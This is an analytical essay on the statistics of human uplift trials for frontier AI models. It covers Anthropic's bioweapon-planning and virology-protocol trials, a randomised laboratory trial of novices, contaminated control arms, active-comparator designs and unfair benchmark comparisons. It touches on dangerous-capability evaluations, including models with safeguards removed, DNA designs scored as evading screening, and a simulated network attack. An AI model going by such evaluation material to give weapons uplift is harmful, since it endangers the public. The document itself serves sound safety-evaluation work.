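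| Success without and with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.1 | 430 |
| 5% and 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 40% and 80% | 40 points | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20 |

The middle row is close to the overall result of Zhang and colleagues, who found that AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Their headline figure, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI.

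Estimating marginal risk requires the difference in success rates, because it gives the number of extra successes. A ratio is useful when success is much rarer in the real world than in the trial, since a risk modeller can multiply the real-world rate by it. That assumes the ratio stays the same at the lower rate, which the trial can't confirm. The control arm's success rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If a quarter of the control arm succeeds, no model can raise success more than fourfold.

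### Anthropic's trial of weapons planning

This ceiling affected a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, in the same Opus 4 card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

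| Group | Average mark | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant added risk. With the control group at 25%, a ratio of 5 would have required an average mark of 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 75 points. On that reading, the trial could not have met either criterion for significant added risk, however good the model was.

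Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was close to the lower limit, but it depended heavily on the few people in the control group. The ratio would have been 3.15, above the limit, if they had averaged 20%, and 2.1 if they had averaged 30%. Both averages are well within the ± 13 that Anthropic reported. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out dangerous uplift, which was one reason for the stronger safeguards on Opus 4. That caution was reasonable, given how imprecise the trial was.

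The ratio compares average marks rather than chances of success. No participant in either group wrote a plan without critical errors. Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans, but that doesn't mean 2.53 times as many of them would have succeeded.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic called the trial controlled but did not mention random assignment, and it tested an earlier, probably less capable snapshot of Sonnet 4. It also reported a ratio of 1.53 for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, after Deloitte had updated the rubric, so differences between models' figures may partly reflect the rubric. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, uses this trial as an example of a valuable test that is less useful if others cannot examine its method.

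### A trial in a real laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on work with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks representing the kinds of work involved in producing a virus, and staff gave them goals but no instructions.

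The researchers took several precautions against misleading results. They registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance so that they could not pick a more striking one later. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, which reduced the chance that the trial would measure unfamiliarity with chatbots.

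Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. In absolute terms, a standard approximation, which is rough with so few successes, puts the success rate with AI between 9 percentage points lower and 6 points higher than without it. These models may have doubled a small chance of success, but they probably did not make success likely.

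The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against modest uplift.

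There were some signs of such uplift. The arm with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference, was 0.059. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and the p-value fell to 0.025, but excluding people after random assignment can make the arms unlike each other again. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test than as a finding.

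Zhang and colleagues had found large uplift with models of the same generation. The results most likely differ because the tasks in Zhang's study were done on a computer, while those in Hong's required practical skill. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also gave many wrong details in the most technical task, and novices would have struggled to notice them.

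People may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A trial measures the model and its user together, so it may understate what a more practised user could do. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, considered its use for decisions. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave later trials a measured baseline for what novices can do without AI, which people had disputed. But it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. Developers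 usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests used for each release can be trusted. He limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

All these results concern models that are now several generations old, so they are poor evidence about what a novice could do with Claude Mythos 5.2. No published trial of similar size has repeated the laboratory work with a 2026 model.

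### Describing or testing

Most organisations cannot run a trial with 153 people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. They attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with o1 finished it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

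After this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to define. They recommend splitting a procedure into segments, letting everyone attempt each segment even after failing an earlier one, and recording in detail what people do and where they get stuck. Observers can learn things this way that a success rate doesn't show. In early sessions, for example, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Developers can use such details to see where a safeguard might work or what a better model would change.

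They are right that ten people are too few for a statistical test. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. Under the 2026 guidelines, a new causal claim about AI should have a p-value below 0.005. With five people in each arm, a two-sided test could not reach that level even if all five succeeded with AI and nobody succeeded without it.

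The results are also fragile because the numbers are small. The paper gives the control group's total after second attempts as three out of five, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. The group with AI had four successes, so the difference is 20 percentage points if the control group had three and 40 if it had two.

Numerical estimates are still useful because someone has to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. If researchers publish only descriptions, readers will divide 60% by 20% themselves and conclude that AI tripled the success rate. Reporting an estimate with an interval is more honest. By the same rough approximation as before, the interval for the pilot's 40-point difference runs from about −15 to +95 points, so decision-makers should not rely on that difference.

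An interval is also more useful than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" because one of the two possible errors can be worse than the other. The 0.005 threshold makes readers less likely to believe in effects that don't exist, which is sensible for claims that AI makes workers more productive. But it also makes real effects harder to detect: a trial would need about 730 people per arm instead of 430 to detect a rise from 5% to 10% with the same power. When the question is whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, so a developer should look at the top of the interval.

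Researchers can combine the two approaches, as Hong and colleagues did when they registered a main outcome and also tracked 22 steps within the tasks. In 21 of those steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it, which suggests that AI helped people get started more than it helped them finish. For a pilot with ten people, description is the best use of the data, and it can help in designing a larger trial. It is a poor basis for a release decision, but the Opus 4 trial had to be used for that purpose with groups nearly as small.

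### The disappearing arm without AI

It is also becoming hard to create a control group without AI, and larger groups would not fix this. Ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. In the programmers' trial, Becker and colleagues banned generative AI in the control condition but allowed search engines, which sometimes use it. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a Google setting that leaves out the AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the laptops and the network, and banned messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help.

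Participants in the control group can also secretly use the AI they are supposed to do without, which researchers call contamination. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. Suppose that AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group's success rate then rises to 25%, and the trial finds an uplift of 15 points instead of 20. Contamination therefore makes a model look less useful, and so less dangerous, than it is.

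The practitioners suggested remedies such as monitoring, restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to cheating. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Strict control works best in a short trial on the researchers' own premises, but that is also the setting least like ordinary work.

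Some people now refuse to work without AI. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time, more of the programmers it approached declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

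This behaviour biases the result even though the tasks people submit are still assigned at random. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer withholds half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the trial measures a saving of only 12.5%.

The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the benefit and thinks the true effect is probably larger. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back tasks that seemed too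 important or daunting to attempt without AI.

METR has considered several new designs, each with its own drawback. More people might accept the restriction in shorter trials with higher pay, but researchers would learn less about long-term use. If the researchers set the tasks, participants can't withhold any, but the work is less realistic. Assigning each participant to work either with or without AI on every task would also stop them from choosing tasks strategically. However, it would put off even more of those who depend on AI, and it would need more participants for the same precision.

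Even if enforcement were perfect, the control group might not represent workers from before AI was common. Someone who has used AI every day for two years and then loses it for a trial has different habits from a worker in 2022, and perhaps less practice at searching. Researchers also cannot hide which arm people are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to find it less helpful. Such expectations may affect how hard people try.

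A control group without AI still suits a comparison with the tools of 2023, if researchers can maintain it. To isolate what one new release adds, researchers need to give the control group the model people would otherwise use.

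## Active-comparator trials of a new model

Medical researchers face the same choice of control group. When a disease already has a treatment, patients who don't get a new drug will usually get the old one, so doctors need to know how the two compare. A control treatment that is known to work is called an active comparator, or active control.

Drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan share a guideline on choosing a control group, ICH E10, drafted by the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The US version is the Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The guideline is still in force in Europe, where the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* lists it as the current version.

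### A placebo, an existing drug or both

In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly give patients either the new drug or a dummy that looks the same. Some patients recover on their own, some feel better because they expect to, and doctors who know which patients got the drug may judge their progress more generously. Because the dummy looks like the drug, these influences affect both groups equally, so any difference beyond chance comes from the drug. The trial shows whether the drug works and how well, but not whether it is better than what patients already take.

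In an active-control trial, the control group gets the existing drug. If the new drug does better, it works, and it works better than the old one. A tie is harder to interpret, because two drugs also look alike when neither has worked, which can happen even with a good comparator. According to the FDA, well-run trials in depression, anxiety and several other conditions often fail to show that established drugs beat a placebo. In such a trial, an ineffective new drug could tie with an effective old one. The trial would lack assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

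A three-arm trial gives one group a placebo, one the old drug and one the new drug. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug, so a new drug that does as well as the old one probably works too. Researchers can make the two drug groups larger than the placebo group, which makes the comparison between the drugs more precise and lowers each patient's chance of getting the placebo.

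It is generally unethical to give patients a placebo when an available treatment would prevent death or permanent harm. Researchers can instead compare the new drug only with the standard treatment, or run an add-on trial, in which everyone gets the standard treatment and a random half also get the new drug.

### The same three arms for an AI model

In an AI trial, the three groups would have no model, an earlier model and the new model. All of them can usually search the internet, so the design resembles an add-on trial with web search as the standard treatment. If higher results are better, the averages are related as follows:

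new − none = (new − old) + (old − none)

The first term on the right is what this release adds for someone who would otherwise use the earlier model. The second is a check on the test, because a model already known to help should beat the internet alone. The sum on the left is the uplift from having any model, which a developer needs if its baseline is the tools of 2023.

The table gives invented results that measure people's errors on a task, so lower numbers are better. We assume the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

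| No model | Earlier model | New model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4 | The test works, and the release adds help |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | The test works, and the release adds little on this task |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | The new model is the first to help |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Either neither model helps or the test cannot detect help |

A trial with only the first and third columns could not distinguish the top two rows by their pattern, because the new model would beat the internet in both. With only the second and third columns, it could not distinguish the second and fourth rows that way, because both would be ties.

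Most uplift trials have two arms, which is one reason the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is hard to interpret. The models may have given little help, or the trial may have been unable to detect the help they gave. A third group with an experienced biologist on call would have helped to tell which. If even that group had rarely finished the tasks, they would have been too hard to reveal much about AI.

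### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists is the closest published example of a three-arm trial of a new model. None of the biologists had a background in biological weapons or defence. Graders marked their virus-recovery protocols against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

Anthropic also included results from an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, and had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a human.

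| Group | People or runs | Days in which to finish | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | | 4.0 |

The later trial had an internet-only control group of six people, and the earlier trial had its own control group of eleven. The system card shows the six people's average score only in a chart. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the card, puts their average rubric score at 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for Mythos Preview alone.

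Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures on average than those written with Opus 4.6, a reduction of about a third. This difference estimates how much the new model added over the earlier one. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview protocols as better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 protocols, but used "significantly better" only when comparing them with the control group's. The best protocol in each model group had two critical failures, and nobody wrote a complete protocol.

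The uncertainty depends on how much individuals differed, but the card's text doesn't give a standard deviation. If it was 3 critical failures, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two models runs from 0.4 failures in favour of Opus 4.6 to 5.0 in favour of Mythos Preview. The new model may have removed anywhere from none to most of the errors people made with the old one.

Under the same assumption, the averages of groups of six and twelve people have to differ by about 3.2 critical failures to be significant at the 5% level, so the people with only the internet must have averaged at least about 7.5. That difference is evidence that the trial could detect a large effect, but not that it could detect a smaller one, such as the gap between two successive models.

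### A newer model with a worse result

People using Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people using the earlier Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore falls from 2.3 failures against Opus 4.6 to 1.3 against Opus 4.5.

At least two things other than a decline in the model's ability could explain the gap. The groups in the earlier trial had four days to complete their 16 hours of work, while those with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had three. The gap could also be due to chance. With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 3, the interval around a difference of 1.0 extends almost three failures in either direction.

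In the drug guideline's terms, the Opus 4.5 group is an external control, meaning it came from outside the trial. The FDA considers external controls usable only in unusual circumstances, because researchers can't ensure that the two groups were alike or were otherwise treated the same. Anthropic acknowledged the difference in days, but the chart still encourages readers to compare all the groups.

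A control group in each trial makes such a comparison somewhat better, as an earlier case shows. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared that model with Claude Opus 4, whose users had only two days. The average rubric scores were 0.668 with Opus 4.5 and 0.498 with Opus 4. Anthropic also divided each score by that of the trial's control group, which worked without a model, and got ratios of 1.97 and 1.82. The control groups must therefore have scored about 0.34 and 0.27, so people without a model also did better in the trial with more time.

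Subtracting each control group's score leaves an uplift of about 0.33 for Opus 4.5 and 0.22 for Opus 4. The gap between the models is about 0.105, nearly two fifths less than the apparent gain. This correction assumes that extra days help people equally with and without a model, and it adds the random error of two small control groups. Randomly assigning each volunteer in a single group to one of the two models avoids both problems.

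The threshold for a notable result also changed between the trials. For the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered in advance that an average below 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the maximum, would be an important signal. In the Mythos Preview card, the threshold was 1.8, a tenth of the maximum. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 was slightly below the old threshold but far above the new one.

Anthropic had warned in the earlier card that it might revise the mark, which it called highly conservative. It justified the stricter mark by noting that the protocol is already published, and it now used the trial as evidence about known weapons, not about a higher level of danger. These arguments are reasonable, but the April card does not say the new mark was registered in advance. A direct comparison with an earlier model has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on where the developer sets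 the mark.

### How many people a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each arm when the outcome is an average:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation and d is the difference that the trial should be able to detect. The value z_a is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z_b is 0.84 for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 3 and a difference of 2.3,

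n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2.3² ≈ 27

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting half that difference takes four times as many people.

| Standard deviation | People per arm to detect 2.3 failures | People per arm to detect 1.15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 27 | 107 |
| 4 | 48 | 190 |

The assumed standard deviation of 3 is plausible. If the actual value had been below about 2.6, the 2.3 gap would have been significant in an ordinary test even with groups of ten and twelve, and Anthropic would presumably have reported this. With a standard deviation of 3, the trial had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3.

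Active-comparator trials tend to need more people than trials with no active comparator, because two working drugs usually differ less from each other than either does from a placebo. The FDA lists this need for more people among the disadvantages of active-comparator trials. The same is likely true of trials comparing two successive models. Three arms of 27 people would take about 1,300 hours of work by biologists with PhDs, before any grading, and three arms of 107 would take more than 5,100 hours.

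The formula should use the smallest difference that would change a decision. The difference of 2.3 failures that Anthropic observed is a poor substitute, because an estimate from such small groups could easily be twice the true value. It is unclear what difference would matter here. One critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 matters mainly if it brings some people close to zero. A trial that measured the share of people with no critical failures would reflect the danger better, but if that share is tiny in every group, it would need far more people than a trial that compared averages.

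Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by measuring skill beforehand. If everyone takes a short virology test whose scores have a correlation r with the final outcome, adjusting for those scores multiplies the required number by about 1 − r². A correlation of 0.6 would reduce 27 people per arm to about 18. Participants have to take the test before they learn which model they will use, because knowing this could affect their scores.

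### Trials of Anthropic's later models

Human trials of any kind are uncommon among AI developers. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed seven developers, of which only Anthropic had reported a trial. The criticisms here therefore concern a company that had published more of this evidence than the other six.

Anthropic's later trials are less useful for comparing models than the virology trial. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic gave seven chemists with PhDs access to the model and three others access to only the internet. It reported significant uplift over the control group, but no group used an earlier model. In a trial of biological scenarios, all five teams of three used Mythos 5. Such trials can reveal weaknesses in the plans people make with the model, but they can't show how much better those plans are than what people could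 have made with Mythos Preview.

Another exercise with Mythos 5 compared people instead of models. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had plant pathology specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had removed the specialists' advantage. However, if the teams were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places on a given measure 20% of the time by chance. Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

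For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated this exercise with five biologists and again reported no comparison group working without the model or with an earlier one. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but programmers in METR's first trial relied on the same kind of impression and misjudged their own speed. The closest thing to a comparison with the predecessor came from biology experts who had tested both models for dangerous abilities and rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5. People who have used both models can notice differences that a score misses, but they know which model is newer and have gained experience since testing the first.

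Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. The system card compares the two models' scores. Relying on automated tests is a sensible way to save money if the comparison is reliable, and on many tasks the comparison can be much more precise than a trial with thirty people.

### Running both models on the same questions

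When two models are tested on the same benchmark, some questions will be easy or hard for both. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by first calculating the difference between the models' scores on each question, then the average of those differences and its standard error.

Suppose that an old model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly (60%) and a new one answers 134 (67%). The detailed results are:

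| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 112 | 8 |
| Old model wrong | 22 | 58 |

The difference is 7 percentage points. If we treat the scores as though they came from separate sets of questions, its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. The 95% interval then runs from −2.4 to +16.4 points, so the models could be equally good.

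In a paired comparison, the 170 questions on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference. The new model wins b = 22 of the rest and the old model wins c = 8. With n questions in all, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(30 − 14² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The interval is now from +1.7 to +12.3 points, which excludes zero. An unpaired comparison would need more than 600 questions per model to be this precise.

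Readers can't do this calculation from the two totals. With scores of 120 and 134, the models could disagree on anywhere from 14 to 146 questions, and the standard error could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.0 points. The developer has to publish the results for each question, or at least the number of questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

Pairing, which means comparing two models' results on the same questions, can make small gaps detectable. If the models disagree on only 6% of the questions, telling a score of 0.81 from one of 0.79 takes about 570 questions, instead of 3,000 without pairing.

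A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers often repeat the test. On a set of hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, averaged ten runs for older models and five for newer ones. More runs give a more precise score on the tasks in the test, but they don't make those tasks more representative. For k runs on each of n tasks, the squared standard error of the average difference is

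v_tasks / n + v_runs / (nk)

where v_tasks is the variance of the models' true difference from task to task, and v_runs is the variance from one run to the next. Suppose that there are 20 tasks, with variances of 0.04 and 0.25. The standard error is 12 percentage points with one run per task, 5.7 with ten and 4.5 with a thousand. The last 990 runs achieve little, and only more tasks would bring the error much lower.

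Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 eight attempts each at an RNA sequence design task. Mythos Preview's top designs scored 11.22 on average, and Opus 4.8's scored 10.06. More attempts would make the comparison more precise, but it would still cover only one task.

Pairing also can't correct faulty scoring. On a test in which models design DNA fragments for ten pathogens, the grading script scored Opus 4.8, the weaker model, as evading screening for seven and Mythos Preview for none. If the models were equally good, all seven disagreements would favour the same model less than 2% of the time. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's low score mainly to the script, which had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach.

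### Where AI trials differ from drug trials

AI models are easier to compare than drugs in one respect, because a developer can run an old model and a new one on a benchmark thousands of times under the same conditions without recruiting patients. In the virology trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 averaged by people using it. Anthropic reported no such runs for Opus 4.6. They would have added to the comparison between the models for little extra work, though someone would have had to grade each protocol. A model's performance alone is also not always close to what people achieve with it.

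An active comparator also makes it easier to hide which group people are in, because researchers can put an old and a new model behind the same interface and conceal their names. Some participants may still guess from a model's speed or style, but expectations should affect the two groups more equally than in a trial that compares a model with the internet alone. Volunteers who refuse to work without AI may accept random assignment to one of two models.

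Other features of medical trials are harder to copy. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both drugs, with a break between them to let the first wear off. Because each person serves as their own control, the trial can need far fewer people. If the correlation between a person's two results were 0.5, a crossover version of the virology trial would need about 14 people in total to detect a difference of 2.3, compared with 54 in total for two separate groups.

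Knowledge doesn't wear off as a drug does, so someone who has written a protocol with the old model has already solved part of the problem before getting the new one. If a second attempt has two fewer critical failures whichever model is used, and everyone uses the new model second, the new model will look two failures better than it is. Researchers can randomise the order, but people who start with the better model may still learn more from it and then do well with the worse one, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

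Using a different task for each model reduces this effect if the tasks are about equally hard or researchers assign them at random. This works for programmers like those in METR's trials, who have many separate jobs. It is less suitable for a specialised 16-hour protocol with few close equivalents.

A randomised withdrawal trial may suit people who already use AI every day. In medicine, everyone in such a trial takes the drug for a time, and then a random half switch to a placebo. An AI version could give everyone the new model and then return a random half to its predecessor. This would measure what users lose when they no longer have the new model, which is relevant to a release that the developer can reverse. People returned to the predecessor would keep whatever they had learned from the new model, so the trial might understate what they gained by getting it.

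The biggest practical difference from drug trials is that models change within months. A drug's composition stays the same for decades, so a slow trial remains useful, whereas a year-long AI trial will compare models that most customers no longer use by the time it ends. Each new trial also tends to use a new comparator, so results from different trials can't be compared directly.

Developers could link their trials by keeping one older model as an extra arm in each, with the same task, time limit and rubric. If results with that model changed, the cause would be chance, the participants or the conditions. If the 2026 virology trial had included Opus 4.5 again, Anthropic could have checked whether the lost day explained the worse result with Opus 4.6. With a standard deviation of 3 critical failures, it would have needed about 140 people in each model's group to detect a difference of one.

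## A fair test for the earlier model

A trial can use a suitable comparator and still test it unfairly. Researchers have often compared newer schizophrenia drugs with haloperidol, an antipsychotic in wide use since the 1970s. Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues (2006), in *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked the doses in 49 such trials. In more than 90% of them, the average dose was above the 1 to 6 mg a day that US guidance gave for moderately ill patients. In about a third, it was above 15 mg, the top of the usual range for severely ill patients.

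The benefit of haloperidol levels off above about 3.3 mg, but its side effects, especially problems with movement, increase with the dose. The excessive doses used in trials therefore made the newer drugs look gentler. Hugenholtz and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 trials in which, after adjustment for these doses, the newer drugs' advantages in effectiveness and overall tolerability disappeared and only a modest advantage in movement problems remained. Some very ill patients need high doses, but these trials seldom included them.

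Testers of AI models can make a similar mistake by giving the older model a worse harness, a smaller computing budget or an unsuitable prompt, or by leaving its safeguards on.

### Harness and tools

In Anthropic's code-speedup test, the ranking of the two models depends on the harness.

| | Standard harness | Experimental harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190-fold speedup | 427-fold speedup |
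| Claude Mythos Preview | 399-fold speedup | not reported |

The experimental harness improved Opus 4.6's result 2.2-fold, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 2.1-fold lead in the standard harness. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 just misses the eight-hour mark in the standard harness but easily passes the 40-hour mark in the experimental one.

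The result that matters most, Mythos Preview's speedup with the experimental harness, is missing. If the harness helped Mythos Preview as much as it helped Opus 4.6, the new model would reach a speedup of about 900. If the harness only supplies something Mythos Preview already does unaided, the new model's speedup would stay near 400, about the same as Opus 4.6's best result.

Tools can have a similar effect. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and other items in screenshots, Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% and Mythos Preview 79.5% without tools. With tools for analysing images, they scored 83.1% and 92.8%. The tools cut the gap from 21.8 to 9.7 points, and Opus 4.6 with tools beat Mythos Preview without them. Anthropic had added these tools and changed the grading since its earlier system cards, so it retested the older models instead of reusing their old scores.

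A model's context limit is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, it can take into account at once. Anthropic also had to fix a bug in its AI research tasks that had set this limit to 200,000 tokens even for models that could handle a million. It then ran Opus 4.6 again. The card gives only the updated scores, so readers can't tell how much the bug had lowered the original ones.

### Tokens, time and money

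A model usually does better if it can use more tokens, so a report should give the token budget with each score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, slightly above Opus 4.6's 83.7%. Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million, so the gap would probably have been larger at equal budgets.

Models given the same token limit can still cost different amounts to run. Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same token limit, Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. GPT-5.5 was about four to five times cheaper per token, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an essay published a month after Mythos Preview's announcement.

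Suppose the true success rates are 30% for Mythos Preview and 20% for GPT-5.5, and that four attempts with GPT-5.5 cost the same as one with Mythos Preview. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. GPT-5.5 is therefore far ahead at equal cost, even though Mythos Preview is ahead at equal tokens. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures don't harm the attacker, who in reality might get caught. Ten attempts per model are also too few to show that the success rates differ.

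Comparing models at equal cost is better for questions about what customers or criminals can do, because they have to pay to use the models. But prices can change suddenly while a model stays the same, so the comparison should include the date of the prices. Comparing models at equal token counts reveals more about the models themselves, although developers divide text into tokens in different ways.

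Time limits also affect the comparison, because they penalise slow models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, stops each task after a fixed time. Anthropic's main table shows Mythos Preview at 82% and GPT-5.4 at 75.1%, a gap of 6.9 points, but OpenAI had obtained the GPT-5.4 score with a specialised harness. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% when Anthropic tested it under the standard limits with OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, which makes the gap 13.7 points. When Anthropic used corrected tasks and allowed four hours, Mythos Preview reached 92.1% and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, a gap of 16.8 points.

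Anthropic gives no score for Opus 4.6 under the longer time limits. The difference between that model's standard score of 65.4% and the new model's 92.1% includes the effects of repaired tasks and about four times as much time, so it doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone.

### Prompts, safeguards and repeated attempts

The wording of a prompt can create a small lead. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), reports that OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on the knowledge test MMLU. OpenAI had prompted the model to reason step by step, but the rival models' scores came from tests without such prompts. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed its own method in a caption but did not make clear that the rivals had been tested differently.

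Safeguards may have put the older model, Opus 4.6, at a disadvantage in the virology trial. People used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic does not use that label for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had its safeguards on, some of Mythos Preview's advantage may have come from Opus 4.6 refusing to answer.

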